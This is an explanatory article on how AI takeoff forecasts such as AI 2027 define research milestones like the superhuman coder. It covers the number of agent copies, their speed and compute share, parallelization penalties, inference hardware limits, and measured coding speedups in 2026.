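# Copy counts, speed and compute share in the definitions of AI research milestones

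## AI research milestones and the speedups assigned to them

A forecast of AI takeoff estimates how quickly AI will go from doing part of human experts' work to outperforming them at nearly everything. Many of these forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which companies use AI to do AI research, the research yields more capable AI, and that AI does the research faster. To track the loop, forecasters name levels of ability in AI research, called milestones. They give each milestone a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI at that level speeds up the improvement of AI software.

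An AI's ability is often only part of a milestone's definition. Forecasters may also specify how many copies of the AI a company can run, how quickly each copy finishes a task, and how much of the company's computing power the copies use.

One prominent set of milestones comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario's lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. The definitions are in two supplements. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones and estimates a speedup multiplier for each. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the earliest of the four will arrive.

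### Choosing experiments, coding them and running them

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power, or compute, to train and run it. It also improves because researchers find better algorithms and data, which make a system more capable with the same compute. This second kind of improvement is called software progress. The AI Futures Project estimated that better algorithms accounted for about half of all AI progress in 2025. The multipliers apply only to software progress.

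Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work behind software progress into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means coming up with ideas, deciding which to try first and interpreting the results, and skill at it is called research taste. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. They expect AI to take over implementation first, because AI can learn from plenty of existing code and because checking whether a program works is easier than checking whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

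Experiments also need chips, which are scarce. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of a company's compute goes into one large training run, and the research teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week. Between these runs, its members debug their code on even smaller ones, and they try successful ideas at larger scales. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the chips. Writing the code in an hour instead of a week saves time, but the experiment still takes just as long to run.

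### The four milestones

The table lists the four milestones and the multipliers Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to them. An "agent" here is an AI worker that carries out tasks on its own.

| Milestone | Skill required | Copies and speed required | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Equal to the best human coder, on the coding tasks in AI research | 30 times as many agents as human staff, each 30 times as fast | March 2027 | 5 |
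| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Equal to the best human AI researcher, on the whole job | Same as for the SC | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better than the best human AI researcher | Same as for the SC | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Vastly better than the best human professional, at every cognitive task | No separate figures; "roughly, an SAR but for every cognitive task" | December 2027 | 2,000 |

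Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly better" for the SIAR as twice as far above a company's best researcher as the best researcher is above the median one. They measure these gaps as ratios, so if the best researcher's labour is worth three times the median researcher's, an SIAR's labour is worth nine times the best researcher's. For ASI they use a similar measure, but apply it to every cognitive task and compare the AI with professionals across a whole field.

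The SC, SAR and SIAR are all defined with the same number of copies running at the same speed, so the increase in speedup from 5 to 25 to 250 reflects greater skill. The SC's speedup of 5, however, reflects the combined effect of skill, number of copies and speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based all four figures on their own estimates and small surveys of researchers, not on measurements, and they call the 5 "just a guess". In the companion forecast, Jurkovic and Lifland give their own estimates for the same milestone. Jurkovic's is 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's is 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40.

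### What makes an AI a superhuman coder

Under the full definition of an SC in *Takeoff Forecast*, the company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent would finish the coding tasks involved in AI research in a thirtieth of the time that the company's top coder needs. The system would also have a wide enough range of expertise to achieve the same speedup over other top coders whose skills complement the first one's.

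Lifland gave a looser version in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. In his version, a company with an SC would be indifferent between the AI and having 30 copies of every human coder, each sped up 30 times.

The definition's ability condition, which sets what tasks the AI must do and how well, covers only coding. An SC must be able to implement experiments but need not decide which ones are worth running. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company, but they do not require it. An SC must code as well as the company's best engineer, and the clause about variety extends this standard to other specialties. An AI that matched one brilliant engineer on training infrastructure but struggled elsewhere would therefore not qualify.

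The remaining clauses are deployment conditions: they fix the number of copies, their speed and the compute they may use.

Both supplements set the number of agents at 30 times the human headcount, but they define that headcount differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland count "human researchers", whereas Lifland and Jurkovic count "human research engineers". For example, a company with 1,000 researchers, 600 of whom are research engineers, would need 30,000 agents under the first wording and 18,000 under the second, even with the same AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also note that one agent may use several copies of the model at once, for example by having each attempt the same task and keeping the best result, so the number of copies may exceed the number of agents.

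Kokotajlo and Lifland measure speed by how long a task takes from start to finish, excluding time spent waiting for experiments, so the AI does not have to write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person. Speed measured this way depends more on the AI's ability than the other deployment conditions do. Faster chips shorten a task, but so does better judgement, since an agent that makes fewer false starts produces less text before it finishes. A company can still slow down a given model, or speed it up within limits, without changing its abilities.

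The 5% share is roughly the share of compute that the authors projected AI companies would use for automated research by the time an SC arrived. It limits how much compute an SC can use, so an AI that matched the best engineer but needed half the company's chips to reach the required numbers would not qualify.

An SC is a system that the company *could* run at this scale, whether or not it does. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the company as well as on the model. If two companies have identical models and equal staffs, it might be that only the one with more chips has an SC.

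Lifland and Jurkovic treated ability and deployment as separable when they forecast the arrival of the SC. They first asked when AI would be able to do the coding work at human cost and speed. They then added a step called "Cost and speed" for the time needed to get from there to 30 times as many agents working 30 times as fast. Lifland's median for this step was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and Jurkovic's was 6. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch put it at 13.5 months. The uncertainty is large (Lifland's 80% interval runs from 1 month to 48), but on any of these medians an AI could have the required coding skill for months before it counted as an SC.

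For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed the ability condition and kept the deployment conditions. An SAR can do the entire job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, with 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast. Its expertise must also be varied enough to match other top researchers with complementary skills. Because coding is part of research, an SC cannot arrive later than an SAR. The two could arrive together if coding were the last skill AI acquired, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR or very close to one.

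### What the progress multiplier measures

The progress multiplier compares two versions of the same AI company, one where researchers use AI to speed up their work on algorithms and one where they are not allowed to. If the company without AI help needs N weeks to make the software progress that the other makes in one week, the multiplier is N. Research that would take T weeks without AI therefore takes T/N weeks with it.

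To make the comparison cleaner, Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest limiting growth in each version of the company's computing power to perhaps 1%, with the same limit on growth in its largest training run. This keeps gains from bigger data centres out of the multiplier. They also allow the company without AI help to use AI in what they call a "static role", such as producing training data or serving as the subject of an experiment, but not to design, code or prioritise experiments.

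For the comparison, Kokotajlo and Lifland project the staff and compute that OpenBrain would have had if its past growth had continued and nobody had automated any research, rather than using the company's actual staff when the AI arrives. They use this baseline for every company, and also use the projected headcount for the "30 times as many agents" in the milestones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a fixed baseline to avoid a multiplier that changes "without changing the AI system". If the baseline were a company's actual headcount, dismissing researchers whom AI had made redundant would shrink the comparison staff and sharply raise the multiplier. An influx of compute could also raise it, because AI can make better use of large amounts of compute than humans can. They describe the fixed baseline as the "least bad solution" they had found.

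Suppose that the imaginary company from earlier has a projected staff of 1,000 researchers, who without AI would need 50 weeks to find a certain set of improvements to their training methods. The company now has an SC. On 5% of its compute it can run 30,000 agents, each of which finishes in one hour a coding job that would take the best engineer 30. Having 30 times as many agents as researchers, each working 30 times as fast, suggests 900 times as much coding work. With a progress multiplier of 5, however, the improvements still take 10 weeks, because humans make most of the decisions about what to try and the experiments have to run on a limited supply of chips. If the company then dismissed 900 of its researchers, the multiplier would still be 5, because the comparison would still be with the projected staff of 1,000.

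The multiplier describes relative speed at a given stage of research, so it does not imply a steady rate of discoveries. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under ordinary human research. A multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but only for a few weeks or months, until the remaining improvements became hard to find. The multiplier also excludes progress from added compute. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, a fivefold speedup in software makes overall AI progress about three times as fast.

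The forecast dates depend directly on these numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that humans working alone would need a median of 4 years to get from an SC to an SAR, if the first SC was not already an SAR. A constant multiplier of 5 would shorten this to just under 10 months, and a multiplier of 2.5 to just over 19 months. Their simulation gives a median of only 0.3 years, mostly because they let the multiplier rise towards 25.

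All of these definitions date from 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since stopped using some of them. The headline milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's human coders but doesn't have to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. The group also renamed the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". Its summer 2026 timelines update also forecasts the automated coder, and in it Lifland describes the SC as "similar but somewhat stronger".

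The change of headline does not settle what the original numbers mean. Suppose a company's model codes as well as its best engineer, as the definition requires, but the company can run only 10 times as many agents as it has researchers, or its agents work only 10 times as fast. It is unclear whether the model would still be an SC and whether its multiplier would still be 5.

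## Copies and speed, and why they are worth different amounts

A company whose model codes as well as its best engineer can still miss the SC definition if it has too few agents or if they are too slow. A shortfall in speed matters more. On the AI Futures Project's current assumptions, a company with 30 times the speed but only 10 times as many agents as staff has about 58% of the coding labour the definition requires, while a company with 30 times as many agents but only 10 times the speed has a third of it. The gap arises because forecasters discount work done in parallel, and the size of that discount is uncertain.

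### Agents and instances

An instance is one running copy of a model, producing one stream of text. An agent may use several instances at once, so when forecasters refer to "30 copies" of each engineer, they mean 30 agents, however many instances those agents use.

The number of instances running can be very different from the number of agents they are equivalent to. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that OpenBrain would have the computing power of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027, and that 5% of it could run about 200,000 instances of an SAR, each producing about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. They treated this workforce as equivalent to 50,000 agents, or one for every four instances, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best humans.

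A company could instead group the same instances into fewer, faster agents. Suppose that a single attempt at a task works half the time, and that a test shows whether it worked. An instance working alone would need two attempts on average. If four instances try at once and their failures are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds on the first attempt. The company then has a quarter as many agents, but each finishes sooner. A description such as "200,000 copies at 30 times human speed" would therefore overstate the projected workforce by a factor of four, because it takes four instances working together to reach that speed.

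### Speed on a task and speed of writing

An instance that produces 400 tokens per second writes far faster than any person, but writing speed alone does not determine how long it takes to finish a task. The instance may write a program in a minute, find that it fails, and start again. An agent that writes at 100 times human speed but throws away nine attempts out of ten is only about 10 times as fast on the task.

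Time spent waiting for code to run limits how much a faster agent can speed up a job. If a job takes an engineer 30 hours, including two hours of waiting, an agent that thinks and writes 100 times as fast would cut the other 28 hours to about 17 minutes, but the code would still take two hours to run. The whole job would finish about 13 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave such waiting out of task speed, so on their measure the agent is 100 times as fast as the engineer. Both figures are correct, but estimating when the work will be done requires the lower one.

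Human review sets another limit. If someone has to spend an hour checking work that would have taken an engineer 30 hours, the job cannot finish more than 30 times as fast, however quick the agent is. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speedup of the whole. Liang (2026) applies the rule to people working with AI agents, using a model in which some fraction of the decisions in a task are new to the agent and need human judgement. Better agents reduce the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting each unit of work, but the total effort still rises in proportion to the size of the task. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from data, but it suggests that an agent's speed on tasks it can finish alone is a poor guide to its speed on tasks that need approval.

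AI can also work around the clock, an advantage that task speed leaves out. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that an AI 30 times as fast as a person might arguably count as 60 or 100 times as fast once human sleep and rest are counted. They considered extra working hours less valuable than an equal gain in thinking speed. Other forecasters include those hours in their speed figures, so two figures for the same AI may differ by a factor of two or three.

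### Why 30 times the speed is worth more than 30 times the workers

Thirty workers can supply as much labor as one worker who is 30 times as fast, but they will usually get less done because some steps have to wait for others and workers duplicate each other's efforts.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell illustrates the problem of sequence with a team of engineers trying to cut the cost of each robot a factory makes. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find a possible improvement, make it and test it, probably several times. AI research is sequential too, because training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more training runs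 at once, but they cannot shorten each chain indefinitely.

Duplication is a bigger problem in research than in manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have discovered only one algorithm. To avoid this, researchers have to spend effort dividing up the work, tracking each other's results and combining them. A single faster worker needs less of this coordination and completes the same sequence of steps sooner.

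Economists represent the loss with an exponent. In a 1995 model of economic growth, Charles Jones made the rate of new discoveries depend on the number of researchers raised to a power between 0 and 1, usually written as λ (lambda). At λ = 1 there is no loss, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. This exponent is the parallel penalty, and a lower value means a greater loss.

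The AI Futures Model applies the same idea to coding, with a default value of about 0.5. It converts parallel labour into serial speed, meaning how much faster the original staff would have to work to get the same amount done:

worth in serial speed = speed of each copy × (number of copies)^λ

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, describes the SC as the company's coders, all as good as its best one, each sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. In this formula, with λ = 0.5, having 30 times as many coders is worth as much as making each one √30, or about 5.5, times as fast. Since each copy is also 30 times as fast, coding would go as well as if the company had its original number of coders, all as good as its best one, working about 164 times as fast (30 × √30).

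The formula can also convert a speedup into a number of workers. To match a 164-fold speedup with people working at normal speed, the company would need about 27,000 (164²) times as many people. A company with 1,000 coders would need 27 million. Multiplying 30 by 30 gives 900, which is correct only if there is no parallel penalty.

The table shows how these results change with the exponent.

| Exponent (λ) | Worth of 30 copies, as a speedup | Worth of 30 copies at 30 times the speed | Human-speed parallel labour needed to match |
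|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 83 | 2.5 million times |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 117 | 148,000 times |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 164 | 27,000 times |
| 0.7 | 10.8 | 324 | 3,900 times |
| 1 | 30 | 900 | 900 times |

Changing the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the workforce's equivalent in serial speed by a factof about four and its equivalent in parallel labour by a factor of about 650. A claim about how many extra engineers AI is worth is therefore much more sensitive to the exponent than a claim about how much faster it makes engineers. Both claims cover only coding labour. Research speeds up far less, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland could give the same workforce a progress multiplier of only 5.

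### How well the evidence supports an exponent of 0.5

Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied". The exponents in use come mostly from work on human organisations and from forecasters' judgement, and they vary widely. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, an ancestor of the AI Futures Model, the size of the parallel penalty can change the timeline by years. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings. Under his aggressive settings, the delay is two years.

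Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also arrives at a lower figure in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His assumptions imply an exponent on labour of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, so doubling the workforce would speed up research by between 7% and 27%. However, his exponent covers both the shortage of computing power and the difficulty of working in parallel, whereas the AI Futures Model handles the shortage of compute in a separate step, so the two figures are closer than they look. Kwa still concludes that the parallel labour added by automation does not translate well into serial labour, and that growth in compute increases research output in his model more than growth in labour does.

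The penalty for adding parallel workers may be milder for AI than for people. When a field expands quickly, salaries rise and employers have to hire less capable people, so part of the diminishing returns an economist sees when comparing spending with results comes from the price and quality of recruits rather than the difficulty of working in parallel. The ten-thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first. Trammell adds that new instances can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, and can share code and experiment records without years of training. He expects the move from human to machine research to bring a large one-time increase in how many workers can be useful at once.

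Copies of one model, on the other hand, tend to make the same mistakes. The four instances' 94% chance of success depended on their failures being independent. If all four misunderstand the task in the same way, the chance stays at 50% and the extra three add nothing. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected SCs to have occasional blind spots of this kind, with only the remaining humans able to bring "fresh eyes". Trammell considers the lack of diversity among today's AI models a severe limitation. He argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. But he thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a model is much easier to retrain than a person.

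A constant exponent may be the wrong description. Any fixed exponent above zero implies that a company could make research go as fast as it liked by adding enough workers. Trammell finds this implausible and proposes that a company can use only so much research labour at any given time, with the limit depending on its tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work. The usual formula may work well enough below this limit, but beyond it extra workers add nothing until the tools improve. If he is right, the 27,000-fold equivalent in the SC example may be impossible, because no organisation could use that many human-speed coders. The 30-fold gain in speed would be less affected, since it doesn't require the company to use more workers at once.

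Real research has more stages than a mathematical model, and some may be slow and impossible to skip. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's summer 2026 update makes a rough allowance for this. In a quarter of his simulations, he requires at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Trammell suggests an experiment that could settle some of this. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed time. The time is fixed because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, and a longer project would mix the two effects. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether the point at which extra agents stop helping can move. Until someone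 has done this at scale, 0.5 is best read as a middling assumption that discounts extra agents more than the 0.7 in Davidson's model but less than the lowest values in use.

### Trading copies for speed on the same chips

If speed is worth more than the number of copies, a company might want to run fewer agents and make each one faster. How far it can make this trade depends on the hardware. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the limits by modelling how chips produce text.

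A language model generates one token at a time. For each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. Several requests can share a single reading, and the group of requests that a chip handles together is called a batch. In the simplest case, with one chip and short texts, the time per token is whichever of these is longer:

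- reading time = (bytes per parameter × number of parameters) / memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = (2 × number of parameters × batch size) / operations per second

Reading time does not depend on the batch size, so at first a company can add requests to the batch without slowing any of them down. This stops when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at about 300 requests with the H100's advertised specifications and two bytes per parameter. Beyond this point, every additional request slows down all the others, and the company would do better to send it to another chip.

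To make each request faster, the company can split the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and the exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. Eventually, adding another chip makes the model slower. Each model therefore has a maximum speed on a given type of chip, even for a company that does not care about cost. Larger models have lower maximum speeds. As a rule of thumb, Erdil finds that a model with four times as many parameters takes about twice as long per token.

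Running a model at its maximum speed takes far more chips per instance than running it at half that speed. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, can reach at most 122 tokens per second on H100s, with 48 chips working on one request. In a more efficient arrangement, eight chips serve 58 requests at once at 61 tokens per second each. The same 48 chips could therefore run 348 instances at 61 tokens per second or one instance at twice that speed.

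The parallel penalty helps determine whether such a trade is worthwhile. At an exponent of 0.5, cutting the number of agents to a quarter halves the value of the workforce, so doubling their speed makes up for the loss only if the company keeps at least a quarter of them. Going from 348 instances to one is clearly not worthwhile, but that is the extreme case, and a smaller increase in speed requires giving up much less. The real trade-off is so steep because of limits on how much data chips can exchange. Ignoring those limits, Erdil calculates that the highest speed would cost only about three times as much per token as the lowest possible price.

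Prices are some indirect evidence of how much customers value speed. A company with a fixed budget and a parallel penalty of 0.5 should be willing to pay twice as much per token for tokens that arrive twice as fast. Erdil found that the speeds and prices offered by commercial providers in 2024 fit better if the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so that doubling the speed makes a token eight times as valuable. For a company choosing how to run research agents, this would imply a parallel penalty of about 0.25. But many of these providers' customers have a person waiting for an answer, so their preferences may reveal little about research.

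Speed can also improve with no change in ability. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those that pass. The method doesn't change the large model's probability of producing each token, so the quality stays the same. Erdil estimates that it doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token. An AI that narrowly missed the SC's speed requirement could meet it after an engineering improvement like this one.

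New chips have done more to increase the number of copies that can be run than to increase their speed. Across the three generations of Nvidia chips that Erdil compared, each generation raised the speed available at a given cost by about 25% and halved the number of chips needed to run an instance of the model. Erdil calculates that the fastest of five large models could reach at most 215 tokens per second on H100s, compared with the 400 in AI 2027, but Kokotajlo and Lifland were projecting two years ahead, to different models and better hardware. They also thought that OpenBrain might have a small supply of specialised chips that could run fewer copies at up to 2,000 tokens per second, letting it give its most urgent work to its fastest agents.

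### The slow corporations thought experiment

Nobody has seen a research team that works 50 times as fast as people do, so it is hard to judge what such a team would achieve. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed imagining a team that is 50 times slower instead. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
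|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents | A company with slower, fewer and less able staff | A future leading AI company | The same company after fully automating AI research |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All equal to the median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All equal to the world's 100 best |
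| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The table gives time as the workers experience it. In one calendar year, AutomatedCorp's staff get through 50 years of thinking, while SlowCorp's staff get through about a week. The number of chips changes in the opposite direction so that all three companies have the same total compute. To a worker who thinks 50 times as fast, the chips seem to run 50 times as slowly, which is equivalent to having a fiftieth as many.

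Greenblatt and Lifland first ask how much progress SlowCorp would make. It has as much compute as NormalCorp, but its staff have only a week to decide what to do with it. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its time or less. If so, NormalCorp is at least 10 times as productive, and the comparable step up to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar gain. His best guess for that gain is about 20 times. Someone who expects full automation to bring only a small speedup, because compute is the constraint, should also expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp. Most people find that hard to believe, and the thought experiment is meant to make them explain why the two cases differ.

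The comparison accounts for the parallel penalty. NormalCorp has five times as many staff as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. The two steps are about equal if the exponent is 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, because the extra staff are then worth about a threefold speedup in each step. The post therefore assumes that the penalty gets harsher as the workforce grows. With a constant exponent of 0.5, the extra staff would be worth a sevenfold speedup in the step to AutomatedCorp but only a 2.2-fold speedup in the step to NormalCorp.

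Greenblatt and Lifland took AutomatedCorp's figures roughly from AI 2027, but they describe a considerably stronger workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland had counted 200,000 instances as 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed, while AutomatedCorp has 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed. With an exponent of 0.5 on the number of copies, AutomatedCorp's labour is worth 3.3 times as much. Its researchers are about as skilled individually, and the increase comes partly from counting round-the-clock work as speed and partly from using 20% of the company's compute to run them instead of 5%.

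The post discusses several reasons why the two steps might not be symmetrical. People need time to settle into a project, so SlowCorp may do badly in a week for reasons that have little to do with speed in general. Greenblatt suggests giving it two weeks if this seems unfair. The steps also treat talent differently. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only raises everyone else to the level of its best, and a few outstanding people may matter more than a high average.

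A more fundamental objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. Removing most of one input from a balanced mix does a lot of harm, but adding more of it may do little good. A farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its wheat, whereas a hundred times as much water would barely help. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced. The compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and research kept progressing throughout.

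A commenter on the post replied that this growth happened gradually and that research methods adapted to it. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips for every researcher and a deadline shorter than a normal training run. It would probably flounder, but largely because its methods were designed for different conditions. A fairer comparison would be with a company that had always worked under those constraints and had therefore automated far more of its experiments. The commenter could no longer guess how such a company would perform. This considerably weakens the argument, which depends on readers having a confident intuition about SlowCorp.

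Another commenter accepted the general argument but thought a 10-fold gain was more likely than a 20-fold one. They reasoned that a thousand research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that managing the groups would become harder as their number grew. A reply considered a harsh case, an exponent of 0.4, in which the 50-fold increase in workers would be worth only about a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp would still have its separate 50-fold gain in speed, so even this penalty for working in parallel would leave most of its advantage in place. The thought experiment cannot establish how much of that advantage survives when compute stays fixed.

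### Speedups seen in 2026

Measured gains in real software work are well below 30-fold, although the available figures don't measure an agent's speed. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI examined the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, focusing on 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models read each accepted change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each contributor on each day.

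| Quarter | Contributor-days in the sample | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

A day with 24 hours of estimated work represents about three ordinary eight-hour days. In the quarterly figures, contributors reached that level on about one day in 12 by spring 2026, up from fewer than one in 100 the previous summer. An engineer who was 30 times as productive would complete 240 hours of work in a day, ten times that level.

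Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the contributors would have written less code or built something simpler, so the hours needed to reproduce their work by hand overstate the time they saved. The estimates are also imprecise. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. A contributor may also have several agents working at once, so a productive day could reflect faster agents, more agents or both.

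A large increase in code speeds up a researcher's whole job by a smaller factor. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) estimated the resulting overall speedup for a researcher who used to spend half of their time coding and gets no help from AI with the other half. In the simplest version of his model, the overall speedup is the increase in code raised to the power of the share of time spent coding, which here is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

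The result hardly changes under different assumptions about how much coding and other work depend on each other. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires a much larger coding speedup. In one such case, Kwa finds that researchers code 23 times as fast, which is close to the SC's requirement, and spend 17% of their time coding, but are only 2.75 times as productive overall.

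Kwa's figures depend on new code being as useful as old code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this would reduce the overall speedup to about 2. People also use AI to write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, which add many lines but little value. Including AI's help with tasks other than coding would raise the figure. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

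## How the compute share limits copies and speed

Every agent uses chips, and a faster agent uses more of them. The SC definition fixes the number of agents, their speed and their share of compute, so it also limits how many chips each agent can use.

### Ten chips per agent

A company meets the deployment conditions if, with every agent running at the required speed,

number of agents × chips per agent ≤ share of compute × total chips

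By Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, OpenBrain has 10 million H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100 chip), so 5% of its compute is 500,000. Divided among 50,000 agents, that is 10 H100-equivalents each. An agent 30 times as fast as a person does as much work as 30 people, so one human-equivalent worker uses a third of an H100-equivalent.

The 50,000 agents are about 30 times the number of researchers that the forecasters expected OpenBrain to have. This implies nearly 1,700 researchers, with about 6,000 chips per researcher. Since 5% divided by 30 is 1/600, each agent can use at most 1/600 of the number of chips its company has per researcher. A company with 12,000 chips per researcher could run each agent on 20 chips and still have an SC.

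This limit can change quickly. In *Compute Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) projected that the leading company would average 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, when the SC arrives in the scenario, and 15 million in the last quarter. If the required number of agents stayed at 50,000, the limit would rise from 7 chips per agent to 15. A model that needed 10 chips per agent would fall short in the first quarter but qualify by the third, even if its coding ability stayed the same.

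The number of chips an agent needs also depends on how fast it has to run. Dean compared two ways of running a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expected to exist in 2027. Fitting as many copies as possible into memory would allow 440,000 copies to run at 45 tokens per second. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips would allow 1,000 copies to run at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy runs 30 times as fast in the second arrangement, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output is 93% lower. Dean assumed that connections between chips would not slow the second arrangement down, which is optimistic given the limits Erdil found. Meeting either the copies condition or the speed condition on 5% of compute is therefore much easier than meeting both at once.

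### What an agent costs in dollars

Rental prices give a rough idea of what ten chips are worth. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, an article for the cloud marketplace Akash, put the cost of an H100 at about $2 to $12 an hour, with a market median near $3.39. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists a higher prepaid Amazon price of $5.97 an hour. Dean's figures for the leading company's spending and chips in 2027 imply a lower cost of about $11,000 per H100-equivalent per year, because he expected newer chips to provide the same computing power for less money.

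| Price assumed | One chip for a year | One agent (10 chips) for a year | One human-equivalent worker for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's projection for 2027 | $11,000 | $110,000 | $3,700 |
| $3.39 an hour | $29,700 | $297,000 | $9,900 |
| $5.97 an hour | $52,300 | $523,000 | $17,400 |

Lifland and Jurkovic also describe the SC more loosely, as doing tasks "30x faster and 30x cheaper" than the best human researchers. If an agent costs as much per year as a person but works 30 times as fast, each task costs one-thirtieth as much. At $3.39 an hour, the AI would be 30 times cheaper than an engineer who costs the company $297,000 a year. It would be about 50 times cheaper than an engineer who costs $500,000, or 136 times cheaper at Dean's price. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI companies pay their top researchers very highly, so the AI's cost advantage over the best people would be even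 larger.

Counting working hours makes the AI look even cheaper. A year has 8,760 hours, and a person works about 2,000 of them. If an agent is 30 times as fast as a working person and never stops, it does about 131 work-years of tasks in a year instead of 30. At $3.39 per chip-hour, one work-year would cost about $2,300.

By AI 2027's figures, the formal definition usually requires more than a 30-fold saving. It compares an agent's cost with the company's compute per researcher, whereas the looser phrase compares it with wages. At Dean's prices, 5% of OpenBrain's compute is worth $3.3 million a year per researcher, and the company has to run 30 agents on that amount. Changes in rental prices affect only the looser phrase. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices in 2026. Such a rise makes an agent 40% more expensive relative to an engineer, but the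 agent still needs ten chips.

### Where the 5% came from

The 5% comes from Dean's projection of how the leading company would divide its compute, in which the share for running AI researchers rises from 4% in 2026 to 6% in early 2027.

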